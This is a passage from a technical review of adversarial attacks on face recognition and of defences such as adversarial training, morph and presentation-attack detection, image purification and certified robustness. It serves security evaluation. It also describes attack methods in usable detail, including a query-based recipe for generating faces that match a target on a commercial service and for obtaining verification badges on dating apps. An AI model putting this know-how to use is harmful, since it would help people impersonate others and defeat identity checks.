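The retraining results cannot be converted into an FNMR, because the retrained systems chose among 100 people they had seen in training and used no threshold. Each person had only one test photograph, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Tong and colleagues also tested verification systems, with a threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%, but did not retrain them. In a black-box test of these systems, attacks using glasses produced an FNMR of 79% on VGGFace and 54% on FaceNet.

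DOA also failed to protect networks against edits to age, lighting or pose. Shapira and colleagues compared it with their own training method, StyleAT. On LFW, with the largest edits from their BoundStyle attack, DOA raised the FNMR of a ResNet from 60.5% to 64.6% and that of a RepVGG from 59.5% to 65.5%. DOA helped against DiffPrivate, probably because that attack adds faint noise.

### How much does StyleAT help?

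Shapira and colleagues altered one image in each mated pair and counted how many pairs still matched. The FNMR under attack is the share that did not. They set the threshold to give an FMR of 1% on unaltered LFW images, and presumably reset it for each trained network. The attacker had full access to the network under test. The table shows the FNMR on 216 LFW pairs before and after adversarial training.

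| Attack and budget | ResNet, undefended | ResNet, StyleAT | RepVGG, undefended | RepVGG, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 6.5% | 2.3% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 16.2% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 29.2% | 15.7% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 60.5% | 49.3% | 59.5% | 45.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 28.2% | 13.4% | 27.3% | 7.4% |
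| DiffPrivate, 5 | 58.3% | 45.8% | 56.5% | 35.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 66.2% | 52.8% | 62.0% | 50.0% |

At small and medium budgets, adversarial training removed at least half of the false non-matches in most cases. At the largest budgets, about half of the mated pairs still failed to match. The budgets for the two attacks are on different scales, so their values are not directly comparable.

The gains were smaller on 156 pairs from a second collection, VGG-Face. With BoundStyle at a budget of 2, adversarial training lowered the ResNet's FNMR from 40.4% to 34.6%. At a budget of 3, it lowered the FNMR only from 65.4% to 64.7%. The improvement on LFW therefore overstates the gain to expect on other photographs.

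The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 28.6% against BoundStyle and 46.3% against DiffPrivate. These figures do not match its white-box results, where the largest gains are 15.3 and 20.9 percentage points, respectively.

StyleAT lowered error rates against DiffPrivate, an attack it was not trained on, but an experiment on the ResNet suggests that this came mostly from training on faint noise rather than from general resistance to visible edits. Shapira and colleagues trained one version without the added noise. At DiffPrivate's largest budget, this version's FNMR was 62.0%, compared with 66.2% for the undefended network and 52.8% for the full method, so noise training accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain. Against BoundStyle, noise training changed the results by only about one percentage point in either direction.

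Any loss of accuracy on unaltered images is harder to judge. Adversarial training reduced the number of unaltered LFW pairs that failed to match from two to one, so there is no sign of the loss seen in the RobFR models. But one failure among 216 pairs is compatible with a true FNMR anywhere from almost zero to 2.6%. An adversarially trained network could also be as accurate as the original at an FMR of 1% but less accurate at a lower FMR.

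Several differences between the two methods could explain why StyleAT avoided a large drop in accuracy. It starts from an accurate pretrained network. Part of its training loss is computed on unaltered photographs, and only 10% to 20% on images with faint noise. No experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

The results do not show whether training also makes the network worse at telling lookalikes apart. After BoundStyle edits with a budget of 2, people surveyed by Shapira and colleagues recognised only 48% of mated pairs, while the trained networks still matched about 84% on LFW and 65% to 70% on VGG-Face. Shapira and colleagues tested only dodging, so the effect of StyleAT on the FMR under attack is unknown.

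### Can training protect against altered enrolment images?

Training can make a system reject more morphs. *TetraLoss* (Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues, 2024) adds a small four-layer network after an existing recognition model, so an operator doesn't have to retrain the main model. The added network turns each embedding of 512 numbers into a new one of the same length.

The training adds a fourth image to the anchor a, positive p and negative n of the triplet loss: a morph g made partly from the anchor's face. The loss becomes

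L = max(0, d(a, p) + m − min(d(a, n), d(a, g)))

The min term selects the stranger or the morph, whichever is closer to the anchor, and training pushes that image away. Ibsen and colleagues set the margin to 3. Two embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so the loss never falls below 1, and training keeps pushing apart images that are already well separated.

For comparison, they also trained with a plain triplet loss that uses the morph in place of an unrelated person's image, so nothing in the loss pushes the embeddings of unrelated people apart.

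The test was stricter than many because Ibsen and colleagues trained on morphs of 529 people from one collection and tested on a different collection, with morphs from two tools they had not used in training. They set the thresholds using more than two million comparisons between images of different people. The table shows the results for an ArcFace model with a ResNet100 network. Each cell gives the share of morph attacks the system accepted, followed by the FNMR on unaltered images.

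| Training | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 76%, near 0% | about 58%, near 0% | about 28%, near 0% |
| Plain triplet loss | 8%, 17% | 3%, 36% | 1%, 56% |
| TetraLoss | 27%, 1% | 14%, 3% | 6%, 10% |

The plain triplet loss stopped most morphs, but at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% it also rejected 17% of genuine comparisons. This is probably because different people's embeddings moved closer together, so the threshold had to rise to keep the FMR at 0.1%. TetraLoss let through more morphs but rejected only 1% of genuine comparisons.

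At the same FMR, TetraLoss cut the acceptance of morphs from 76% to 27%. The undefended model did nearly as well with a stricter threshold, accepting about 28% of morphs at an FMR of 0.001%, with an FNMR still near zero. On these photographs, an operator willing to accept about 28% of morphs could have raised the threshold instead of training the model with TetraLoss.

TetraLoss is more useful to an operator who needs a lower FMR. At an FMR of 0.001%, it accepted only 6% of morphs but rejected one in ten genuine comparisons. Ibsen and colleagues do not show how the undefended model performs at even stricter thresholds, but they expect its FNMR to rise there. With harder photographs, it would probably start rising at less strict thresholds.

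Each system is judged by RIAPAR, a measure from ISO/IEC 30107-3 that adds the share of accepted attacks to the share of rejected honest users, so lower is better. At an FMR of 0.1%, the plain triplet loss scores 0.25 and TetraLoss scores 0.28, so the triplet loss ranks higher even though it rejects 17% of honest users. The sum gives both rates equal weight, although attacks are rare. If one traveller in 10,000 uses a morph, the triplet loss turns away about 1,700 honest travellers, compared with about 100 for TetraLoss. In exchange, it lowers the one attacker's chance of success to 8%, from 27% with TetraLoss.

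Results also depend on the network. With TetraLoss, a smaller ResNet50 version of ArcFace accepted only 3% of morphs at an FMR of 0.001%, but its FNMR was 29%. Its RIAPAR was 0.32, worse than the 0.25 without TetraLoss.

Medvedev and Gonçalves (2024), in *Quadruplet Loss For Improving the Robustness to Face Morphing Attacks*, tried a similar idea with a different loss. They fixed the FNMR at 1% and measured the average chance that a new photograph of each of the two people would match the morph. For morphs that blend photographs using facial landmarks, this rate was 97.9% with a plain triplet loss and 93.5% with the new loss, so nearly all of these attacks still worked. For morphs from the image generator StyleGAN, the rate fell from 96.8% to 64.2%.

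The larger gain may have little to do with recognising faces. Medvedev and Gonçalves also trained a version with "selfmorphs", which blend two photographs of the same person, as genuine images, so the network could no longer treat the visual traces of morphing as a sign of an attack. The rate for StyleGAN morphs then went back up to 96.7%. Medvedev and Gonçalves conclude that selfmorphs had no significant effect, but this result suggests that the network trained without them had mostly learned to spot traces of the generator. If so, it might offer little protection against a generator that leaves different traces.

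### What if the attacker ignores the perturbation budget?

Adversarial training with a budget of 8 prepares a model for images within 8 brightness levels of a real photograph, but it may not protect against a completely new face. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) shows how to generate new faces that look unlike the target but that the recognition system matches to the target. The attacker can also choose attributes of the generated face, such as its sex.

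The method relies on an observation about embeddings. Take many faces that share an attribute, such as being female, and find the k directions in which their embeddings vary most. When Kim and colleagues combined these directions in different proportions and turned the results back into pictures, they again got faces with that attribute. The attacker therefore looks for the combination closest to the target's embedding. If the target's embedding points in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, the closest combination scores about

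s ≈ √(k ÷ d)

With 100 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the score is about 0.44, which is above the ArcFace threshold of 0.36 but below a strict threshold of 0.54. To reach a threshold T, the attacker needs k ≥ d × T² directions, which is 67 at 0.36 and 150 at 0.54.

An attacker without access to the model cannot see the target's embedding. Instead, they generate one face for each direction and ask the system to compare all 100 with a photograph of the target. Let s be the list of these scores and R the table of scores between the 100 faces themselves. The attacker calculates

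w = R⁻¹ s

and uses the numbers in w as weights to combine the embeddings of the same 100 faces in their own model. A second network turns the result into a picture.

The attacker can submit all 100 images together because, unlike in most query attacks, no query depends on the answer to an earlier one. This makes the attack harder to detect from its pattern of queries. The table R requires another 4,950 comparisons, but the attacker needs to make them only once per recognition service, and they do not involve the target.

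Kim and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's face comparison service. With the better of two image generators, 86% to 94% of attempts succeeded at the default confidence threshold of 80, and 5% to 14% succeeded at a threshold of 99. An attempt counted as successful only if the generated face also had the chosen attribute, so the false match rate under attack is at least this high.

The difference between the two settings fits the formula, since a strict threshold requires more directions than the attacker had. This difference should not reassure operators much, because the attack in *Breaking High Confidence*, which does not impose an attribute, reached 92.8% at a score of 99 with the same number of queries.

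Even perfect adversarial training does not rule out this attack. It would keep a model's embedding almost unchanged when any photograph changes by up to, say, 8 brightness levels, but two pictures that differ by much more than that can still have nearby embeddings. A certified model has the same limitation, because its guarantee also stops at a stated distance from the original image. Such models might make the attack harder for other reasons, for example if their embeddings are harder to turn back into pictures, but the training objective does not require this.

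Training a model to work with a higher threshold could help more directly. Kim and colleagues trained such a prototype from scratch, and it reduced the attack's success rate by more than 80% with the same number of queries. An existing model would reject too many honest users if its threshold were raised. By the formula, though, even the prototype only increases the number of scores the attacker needs.

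An attacker can also target the enrolment image. Kim and colleagues generated profile pictures from their own selfies and uploaded them to three dating apps. The apps compared these pictures with live images of the researchers' unaltered faces and gave the accounts verification badges. A model trained to resist faint changes to the live image would not have prevented this.

### What do tests with one altered image imply about two?

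All the tests of adversarially trained models described here alter only one image in each comparison. Their error rates are still lower limits for an attacker who can alter both images, because that attacker can always leave one unchanged. For the RepVGG trained with StyleAT, an attacker with a BoundStyle budget of 2 on each image can make at least 15.3% of the LFW pairs fail.

These results do not give an upper limit, because a count of failures does not show how close the other pairs came to failing. The medians from Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate. PGD-AT failed on half of the mated pairs when the attacker changed one image by up to 10.3 brightness levels. If the angle between embeddings grows in proportion to the budget, and an attacker who changes both images coordinates the changes perfectly, half of the pairs would fail with a budget of about 5.2 levels on each image. This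 is well below the 8 levels used in training, at which most attacks on a single image fail. Real attacks would probably achieve less, because attackers can rarely coordinate the two changes that well.

The same problem affects training against morphs. Ibsen and colleagues assume the photograph taken at the gate is genuine, so their training never alters it. Suppose the threshold corresponds to an angle of 68.9° and training has moved a morph's embedding to 75° from that of the accomplice's face, so the system rejects the accomplice. If the accomplice can use make-up or patterned glasses to turn the probe's embedding by 6.1° towards the morph, the pair matches again. To find out how often this would work, a tester would have to record the scores of rejected morphs and attack the probes as well.

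## Which other defences protect enrolment and probe images?

Besides retraining the recognition model, an operator can keep altered images out of the system, detect them on arrival, clean them before the network computes an embedding, or use a network with a proven limit on how much an alteration can change its output. These defences also cause errors, usually by refusing honest people. In many published tests, the attacker did not know about the defence.

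### Taking and storing the enrolment image

Supervised live capture stops applicants from submitting a morph or a faintly perturbed photograph. An official takes the photograph, or watches while a booth takes it, and the picture goes straight into the enrolment record. Applicants can still change their own appearance, so the official has to look for make-up, masks and patches like the trigger in FIBA.

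The laboratory attacks on enrolment images start from an image file, so those experiments don't measure how often the attacks would succeed against live capture. The main drawback of live capture is the burden on honest applicants who cannot easily travel to an office or whose photographs keep failing the quality check.

Integrity checks protect an image after capture. The operator computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before each comparison, the system recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. The signature must cover the person's name or record number as well as the hash, because otherwise an intruder could swap two correctly signed images. Signatures are designed to resist an attacker who knows everything except the key, but an insider who holds the key can sign anything. A damaged file or an expired certificate can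 also make the system reject an honest person.

### Comparing the probe with several enrolment images

An operator who holds several photographs of a person, taken on different occasions, can require the probe to match more than one of them, which limits the damage from one altered photograph. In an invented example, a record holds three photographs, one of which an attacker has altered, and a single comparison has an FNMR of 2% and an FMR of 0.1%. In the third column, the altered photograph always matches an accomplice. In the fourth, it never matches its owner, who wants to avoid recognition.

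| Photographs the probe must match | Honest person refused, no attack | Accomplice accepted | Dodger not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0008% | 100% | 0.04% |
| At least two | 0.12% | 0.2% | 4% |
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0001% | 100% |

Requiring two matches works well against both attacks. Accepting any one match lets the accomplice in, as in Lovisotto and colleagues' poisoning attack. The table's figures are calculated as if errors were independent, but a blurred probe would probably fail against all three photographs, so the real refusal rate under the two-match rule would be closer to 2% than to 0.12%. The rule also fails if the attacker supplied two or more of the photographs.

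### Detecting morphs from one image or from a pair

A passport office that receives a photograph usually has nothing to compare it with, so it needs single-image detection, which looks for traces of blending. A border gate also has a live picture of the traveller, so it can use differential detection, which looks for inconsistencies between the two pictures. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana described both uses at a workshop. She considers single-image detection inherently difficult, because morphing tools keep changing and false alarms are expensive. Her team's SelfMAD model learns from artificial traces like those that morphs leave, so it does not depend on examples from particular morphing tools.

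One differential method, demorphing, tries to remove the traveller's face from the passport photograph and reconstruct whoever else is in it. If the photograph is genuine, no second person should emerge. Gates that record short videos can also give less weight to poor frames. A 2026 competition for video-based detectors drew 24 valid entries.

False alarms are a problem here too, because morphs are rare. If 100 of a million applicants submitted one, a detector that caught 90% of morphs and flagged 1% of genuine photographs would send officials about 10,000 honest applicants along with 90 attackers. Officials may also struggle to tell them apart. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented at the workshop, untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends as a match for the fraudster, and teaching them about morphs made only a small difference. Robertson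 recommends choosing staff with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces.

A morph detector can also fail badly against an attacker who knows the detector. O'Haire and colleagues' perturbation cut the area under the curve (AUC) of a nearly perfect single-image detector to 2% on one dataset. Differential detection should be harder to attack this way, because the attacker must prepare the passport photograph before the gate takes its own picture.

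### Is there a live person in front of the camera?

Presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for signs of a mask, a print or a screen, such as flat depth, unnatural texture or a missing response to a challenge. Testers report the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which is the share of attacks that the detector passes as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks. A genuine user whom the detector flags is refused access even if their face matches.

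The detector is usually a neural network, so it has the same weakness as the recognition model. *Robustness of AI-Based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Identity Proofing* (Zakariyya, 2026) presents tests of this weakness from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The tests covered a ResNet50 and a larger pretrained vision transformer on CASIA-FASD, a collection with 1,200 attack images and 455 genuine ones. The two attacks were the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with a budget of 8 brightness levels, and a "Shadow" attack with ten optimisation steps.

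The defence was online hard example mining, which gives more weight during training to the images that are hardest for the detector to classify. Zakariyya reports that it improved resistance to both attacks, and that the transformer detected the Shadow attack with an AUC of 96.75%. The AUC does not measure how many legitimate users the detector would reject at a threshold used in practice.

The slides describe the results as an initial step, limited to one dataset and two attack settings, with no tests of morphs, virtual cameras, document fraud, differences between demographic groups or a complete identity check. Single-step attacks are also weak, and the reported results do not include the stronger attacks listed in the planned evaluation framework, such as projected gradient descent (PGD). Until someone runs those attacks against the retrained detectors, the tests provide little evidence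 of how the detectors would perform against an attacker who knows the defence.

### Did the image come from the camera?

PAD relies on the picture having come from the camera, and injection detection checks that it did. The software can look for virtual-camera programs or signs of a modified phone, and a camera with a secure chip can sign each frame. The service can also flash random colours on the applicant's screen and check that the face reflects them in the right order, which an earlier recording would not show.

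These checks can reject honest applicants who use an old phone, an unusual webcam or video-call software that installs a virtual camera. Laboratory testers know the product they attack, but a product that passes their tests may still be vulnerable to harder attacks. Zakariyya says existing injection detectors are not robust to adversarial changes, although the Turing Institute's tests did not include any such changes.

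### Detecting adversarial images

A detector of adversarial images looks for the alteration, so an operator can use it on both enrolment images and probes. Developers usually train a network on clean and altered examples, but the network may then recognise only the attacks it was trained on. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector that instead models what clean images look like and flags anything too different. The paper reports high detection rates across eight types of attack, including types left out of training.

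The largest recent comparison on faces was a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), which Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, describe. The organisers gave entrants clean pictures from CelebA and LFW, along with copies altered by ten methods:

- Five methods build on repeated FGSM steps. IFGSM is the basic version, MIFGSM adds momentum, DI2FGSM randomly resizes the image, TI-FGSM smooths the gradient, and PI-FGSM places the noise in patches.
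- C&W, L-BFGS and DeepFool look for the smallest change that succeeds.
- JSMA changes the few pixels with the most influence on the result.
- The Evolutionary attack improves random changes by querying a model, without using gradients.

The final test used a private set of good-quality pictures similar to visa photographs, with 11,000 mated and 100,000 non-mated pairs. The organisers made 44,000 dodging attacks with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with two of the four. Only PI-FGSM had appeared in the training data. SI-FGSM computes gradients over several scaled copies of the image. Of the other two methods, one draws a grid of black lines over the face and the other corrupts the most significant bits of the pixel values. Both work without a recognition model and leave obvious marks.

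In the detection track, entrants labelled each image as clean or altered. The organisers ranked the entries on four measures and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The F1 score combines the share of altered images that were flagged with the share of flagged images that were altered.

| Entry | Altered images missed (APCER) | Clean images flagged (BPCER) | F1 | AUC | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
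| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.967 | 99.95% | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.860 | 99.92% | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.950 | 98.88% | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.871 | 99.67% | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 | 46.61% | 16 |

BioLab's small network was trained to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, and it added up the scores for each attack to decide whether an image was altered. BioLab's two entries used the same design with different training lengths and thresholds. They separated clean from altered images almost equally well, but one wrongly flagged five times as many clean images as the other, so the choice of threshold matters as much as the network's design. SaeidUCC's entry labelled every image as clean. The grid of black lines was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's AUC fell to 77.3% on it, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai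 entries stayed above 93%.

Even the winning entry would raise many false alarms at a border gate. It flagged 3.47% of clean images, while the best algorithm in NIST's test wrongly rejects 0.14% of comparisons between visa and border photographs. If the errors were independent, checking both images at every crossing would flag about 6.8% of honest travellers. Checking the enrolment image only once, at registration, would cut the false alarms at crossings by about half.

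Tremoço and colleagues prepared all the attacks on a separate ArcFace model, so none targeted the detectors. An attacker who knew the detector could include it in the calculation. If L is the usual attack objective and A is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker would maximise

L(x′) − λ · A(x′)

where λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. The competition does not show how well any entry would withstand this.

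### How did recognition models do in the same competition?

In the resilience track, entrants submitted recognition models that had to keep working on altered images. The organisers scored each model with

robustness score = (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate)

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and the FNMR are equal. Each attack row below gives the success rate.

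| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | Gradient Ascent-1 | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EER on clean images | 4.11% | 12.90% | 13.11% | 39.24% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.09% | 73.15% | 72.95% | 53.83% |
| Dodging, corrupted bits | 81.75% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63% | 27.57% | 30.52% | 41.15% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00% | 20.81% | 21.90% | 41.30% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84% | 13.87% | 14.07% | 46.82% |
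| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10% | 10.86% | 11.18% | 47.08% |
| Overall EER under attack | 25.93% | 34.35% | 34.71% | 49.62% |
| Overall attack success | 30.84% | 35.44% | 35.78% | 52.50% |
| Robustness score | 0.512 | 0.424 | 0.419 | 0.239 |

Team-Roma won with a FaceNet model and a slight Gaussian blur on every input. Tremoço and colleagues attribute much of this success to the blur, but report no results for the same model without it, and the model was also by far the most accurate on clean images. Privacy tools such as LowKey already include a blur when they compute an alteration, so an attacker who knew of this defence could probably do the same. Another team, Gradient Ascent, used a more elaborate network to restore each image before recognition, and resisted PI-FGSM better than Team-Roma did.

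SaeidUCC used adversarial training, but its result is weak evidence against the method because the model could barely tell people apart even on clean images, where its EER was 39%.

The organisers conclude that dodging did more damage than impersonation for every team. This is true of the first three entries even on just the two attacks used for both aims, but SaeidUCC's model did slightly worse against impersonation than against dodging on those attacks.

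### Cleaning an image before computing its embedding

A cleaning method tries to remove the alteration and keep the face. Simple versions blur or compress the picture. Diffusion purification uses an image generator that has learned to remove random noise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) explains that the method adds noise over several steps until it hides the adversarial pattern, then removes the noise step by step. More noise hides the pattern better, but it also hides details that distinguish one person from another. The main risk is therefore a false non-match for an honest user, although cleaning could also make two people look more alike.

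Kilany and Mahfouz describe a compromise in which the system cleans only images that a detector has flagged. Most honest users' images therefore keep the detail that cleaning would remove, but an altered image that the detector misses is not cleaned.

Attackers have adapted to purification too. The method in the 2025 privacy paper alters photographs in a way meant to survive it, and the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) has a section on attacks that evade DiffPure, the standard purifier of this kind.

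### An artificial immune system that chooses how to clean each image

Ren, Wang and colleagues argue in *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that a single cleaning rule cannot suit every image, because attackers fit the noise to each image and model. Their method builds on eigenfaces, an old technique that describes a face as an average face plus a weighted sum of standard patterns. The first patterns capture broad differences between faces, and later ones capture finer detail.

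The defence works with the 1,500 most important patterns. A neural network examines the incoming picture x, compares its noise with 128 stored noise types, and selects the patterns to keep, about 500 by the end of training. If the columns of a matrix E hold the selected patterns and μ is the average face, the cleaned picture is

x_clean = μ + E Eᵀ (x − μ)

This removes everything that the selected patterns cannot represent. Ren and colleagues call each selection an "antibody". During training, the software tries ten selections per image and makes the better ones more likely. A good selection uses few patterns and brings the embedding and pixels close to those of the clean original. Training also includes FGSM attacks on a slowly updated copy of the defence.

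The researchers altered one image in each pair and measured the equal error rate (EER) on LFW, with ArcFace as the recognition model. The change was 4% of the image's overall magnitude, or about five brightness levels per pixel in a mid-grey picture. Of the nine methods compared, the defence had the lowest EER under all three attacks. The table includes the closest competitor and Zhong and Deng's adversarial training method, MTER.

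| Defence | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 41.97% | 89.49% | 99.71% |
| MTER | 2.62% | 10.03% | 24.89% | 61.06% |
| PIN (fixed selection of patterns) | 1.95% | 6.15% | 7.86% | 29.77% |
| Artificial immune system | 1.01% | 4.46% | 5.01% | 14.19% |
| Artificial immune system, attacker knows of it | – | 10.76% | 24.92% | 38.68% |

An EER near 100% means that the attack has made pairs of images of different people score higher than pairs of the same person. Calculating the EER also involves choosing a new threshold based on the attacked pairs, which a real system cannot do. These figures therefore do not give the FMR or FNMR under attack at the threshold a real system would use.

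The defence raised the EER on clean LFW images from 0.44% to 1.01%. On MegaFace, it raised the EER on clean images from 1.31% to 2.23% but lowered the EER under PGD from 99.09% to 18.63%.

The defence also helped against attacks that did not use the recognition model's gradients. On TALFW, a public set of LFW pictures altered so that the attack would transfer to unknown models, it cut the EER from 39.71% to 20.43%, though PIN did nearly as well at 21.95%. Against the Evolutionary attack on LFW, it made the typical change per pixel after 10,000 steps about 23 times as large for dodging and 37 times as large for impersonation. When the researchers digitally added an adversarial sticker to the foreheads of 1,000 people, 74.4% matched the target without the defence and 1.6% with it.

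The last row of the table is the most important for security. Here the attacker passed each picture through all 1,500 patterns while computing the change, to make it harder to remove. The EER under PGD rose from 14.19% to 38.68%, not far from the 50% that guessing would give. Ren and colleagues point out that this is still better than most competing defences, but those defences faced an attacker who was not trying to evade them. The attack also did not try to predict or influence which patterns the network would select, so the error under a fully informed attack may be higher still.

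### What does a certificate guarantee for a pair of images?

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that stronger or better-tuned attacks have repeatedly weakened detectors and cleaning methods that worked against known attacks. A certificate avoids this problem for changes below a stated size. It is a mathematical proof that no such change can alter the decision, whatever the attacker knows.

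For a pair of face images, the proof can use the earlier two-image bound on angles. Suppose a network is L-Lipschitz before it scales its embeddings to length one, and that the unscaled embeddings of the enrolment image and the probe have lengths R₁ and R₂. A change of size ε₁ moves the enrolment embedding by at most Lε₁, which turns it by at most arcsin(Lε₁ ÷ R₁), provided that Lε₁ is smaller than R₁. The same holds for the probe. If θ is the angle between the embeddings and τ is the threshold angle, the decision cannot change as long as

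arcsin(Lε₁ ÷ R₁) + arcsin(Lε₂ ÷ R₂) < |τ − θ|

Changes to the enrolment image and changes to the probe image use up the same margin. In the earlier example, the mated pair is 45.6° apart and the threshold is 68.9°, which leaves a margin of 23.3°. With L = 1 and an invented length of 5 for both embeddings, the certificate covers a change of 2.6 brightness levels in every colour value of one 112 by 112 pixel image. If the attacker may alter both images equally, it covers only about 1.3 levels in each. If live capture and a valid signature rule out changes to the enrolment image, the whole margin is available for the probe.

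An operator can also use certificates to set a stricter threshold, by accepting only matches that would survive a change of one brightness level in each image. In the same example, this uses up 17.5° of the margin, so a pair must start within 51.4°, which raises the required score from 0.36 to 0.62. Many honest users would then be rejected. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, so two lookalikes who match by mistake can still receive a valid one.

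### What have certified face models achieved?

Published work on certificates for face recognition is at an early stage. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) note that most work on certificates concerns classifiers, and they instead derive a bound for a given pair of face images. The bound applies to any network with L = 1. They describe their experiments as a proof-of-concept implementation, so the method needs more work before a border agency could buy a system that uses it.

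Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, certified existing models against changes in pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. They used randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly varied copies of an input and takes the overall result. Each certificate needed about 10,000 copies, so they certified only 500 generated faces. The certificates hold with high probability, not certainty, and apply to identifying one altered face among many people, not to comparing a pair of faces.

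Under attacks limited to small edits, ArcFace still identified 84.9% of faces correctly, and two FaceNet models identified 76.9% and 71.0%. The share of faces that could be certified against edits of that size was "remarkably low". A missing certificate may mean that an attack exists, or only that the method could not rule one out, so the low share does not establish Pérez and colleagues' conclusion that stronger attacks could fool the models.

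Smoothing can also apply directly to embeddings. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives a certificate for embeddings of length one, though for classifying general images from a few examples rather than faces. The paper identifies the amount of computation as a problem to solve. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant need only one run per image, which makes them more practical for a busy gate.

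Such networks are improving on general images. *LipNeXt* (Hu, 2026) reports models with one to two billion parameters that raise certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 budget of 1. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, that budget allows an average change of only about two-thirds of a brightness level, whereas many attacks on face recognition use changes of 8 levels or more.
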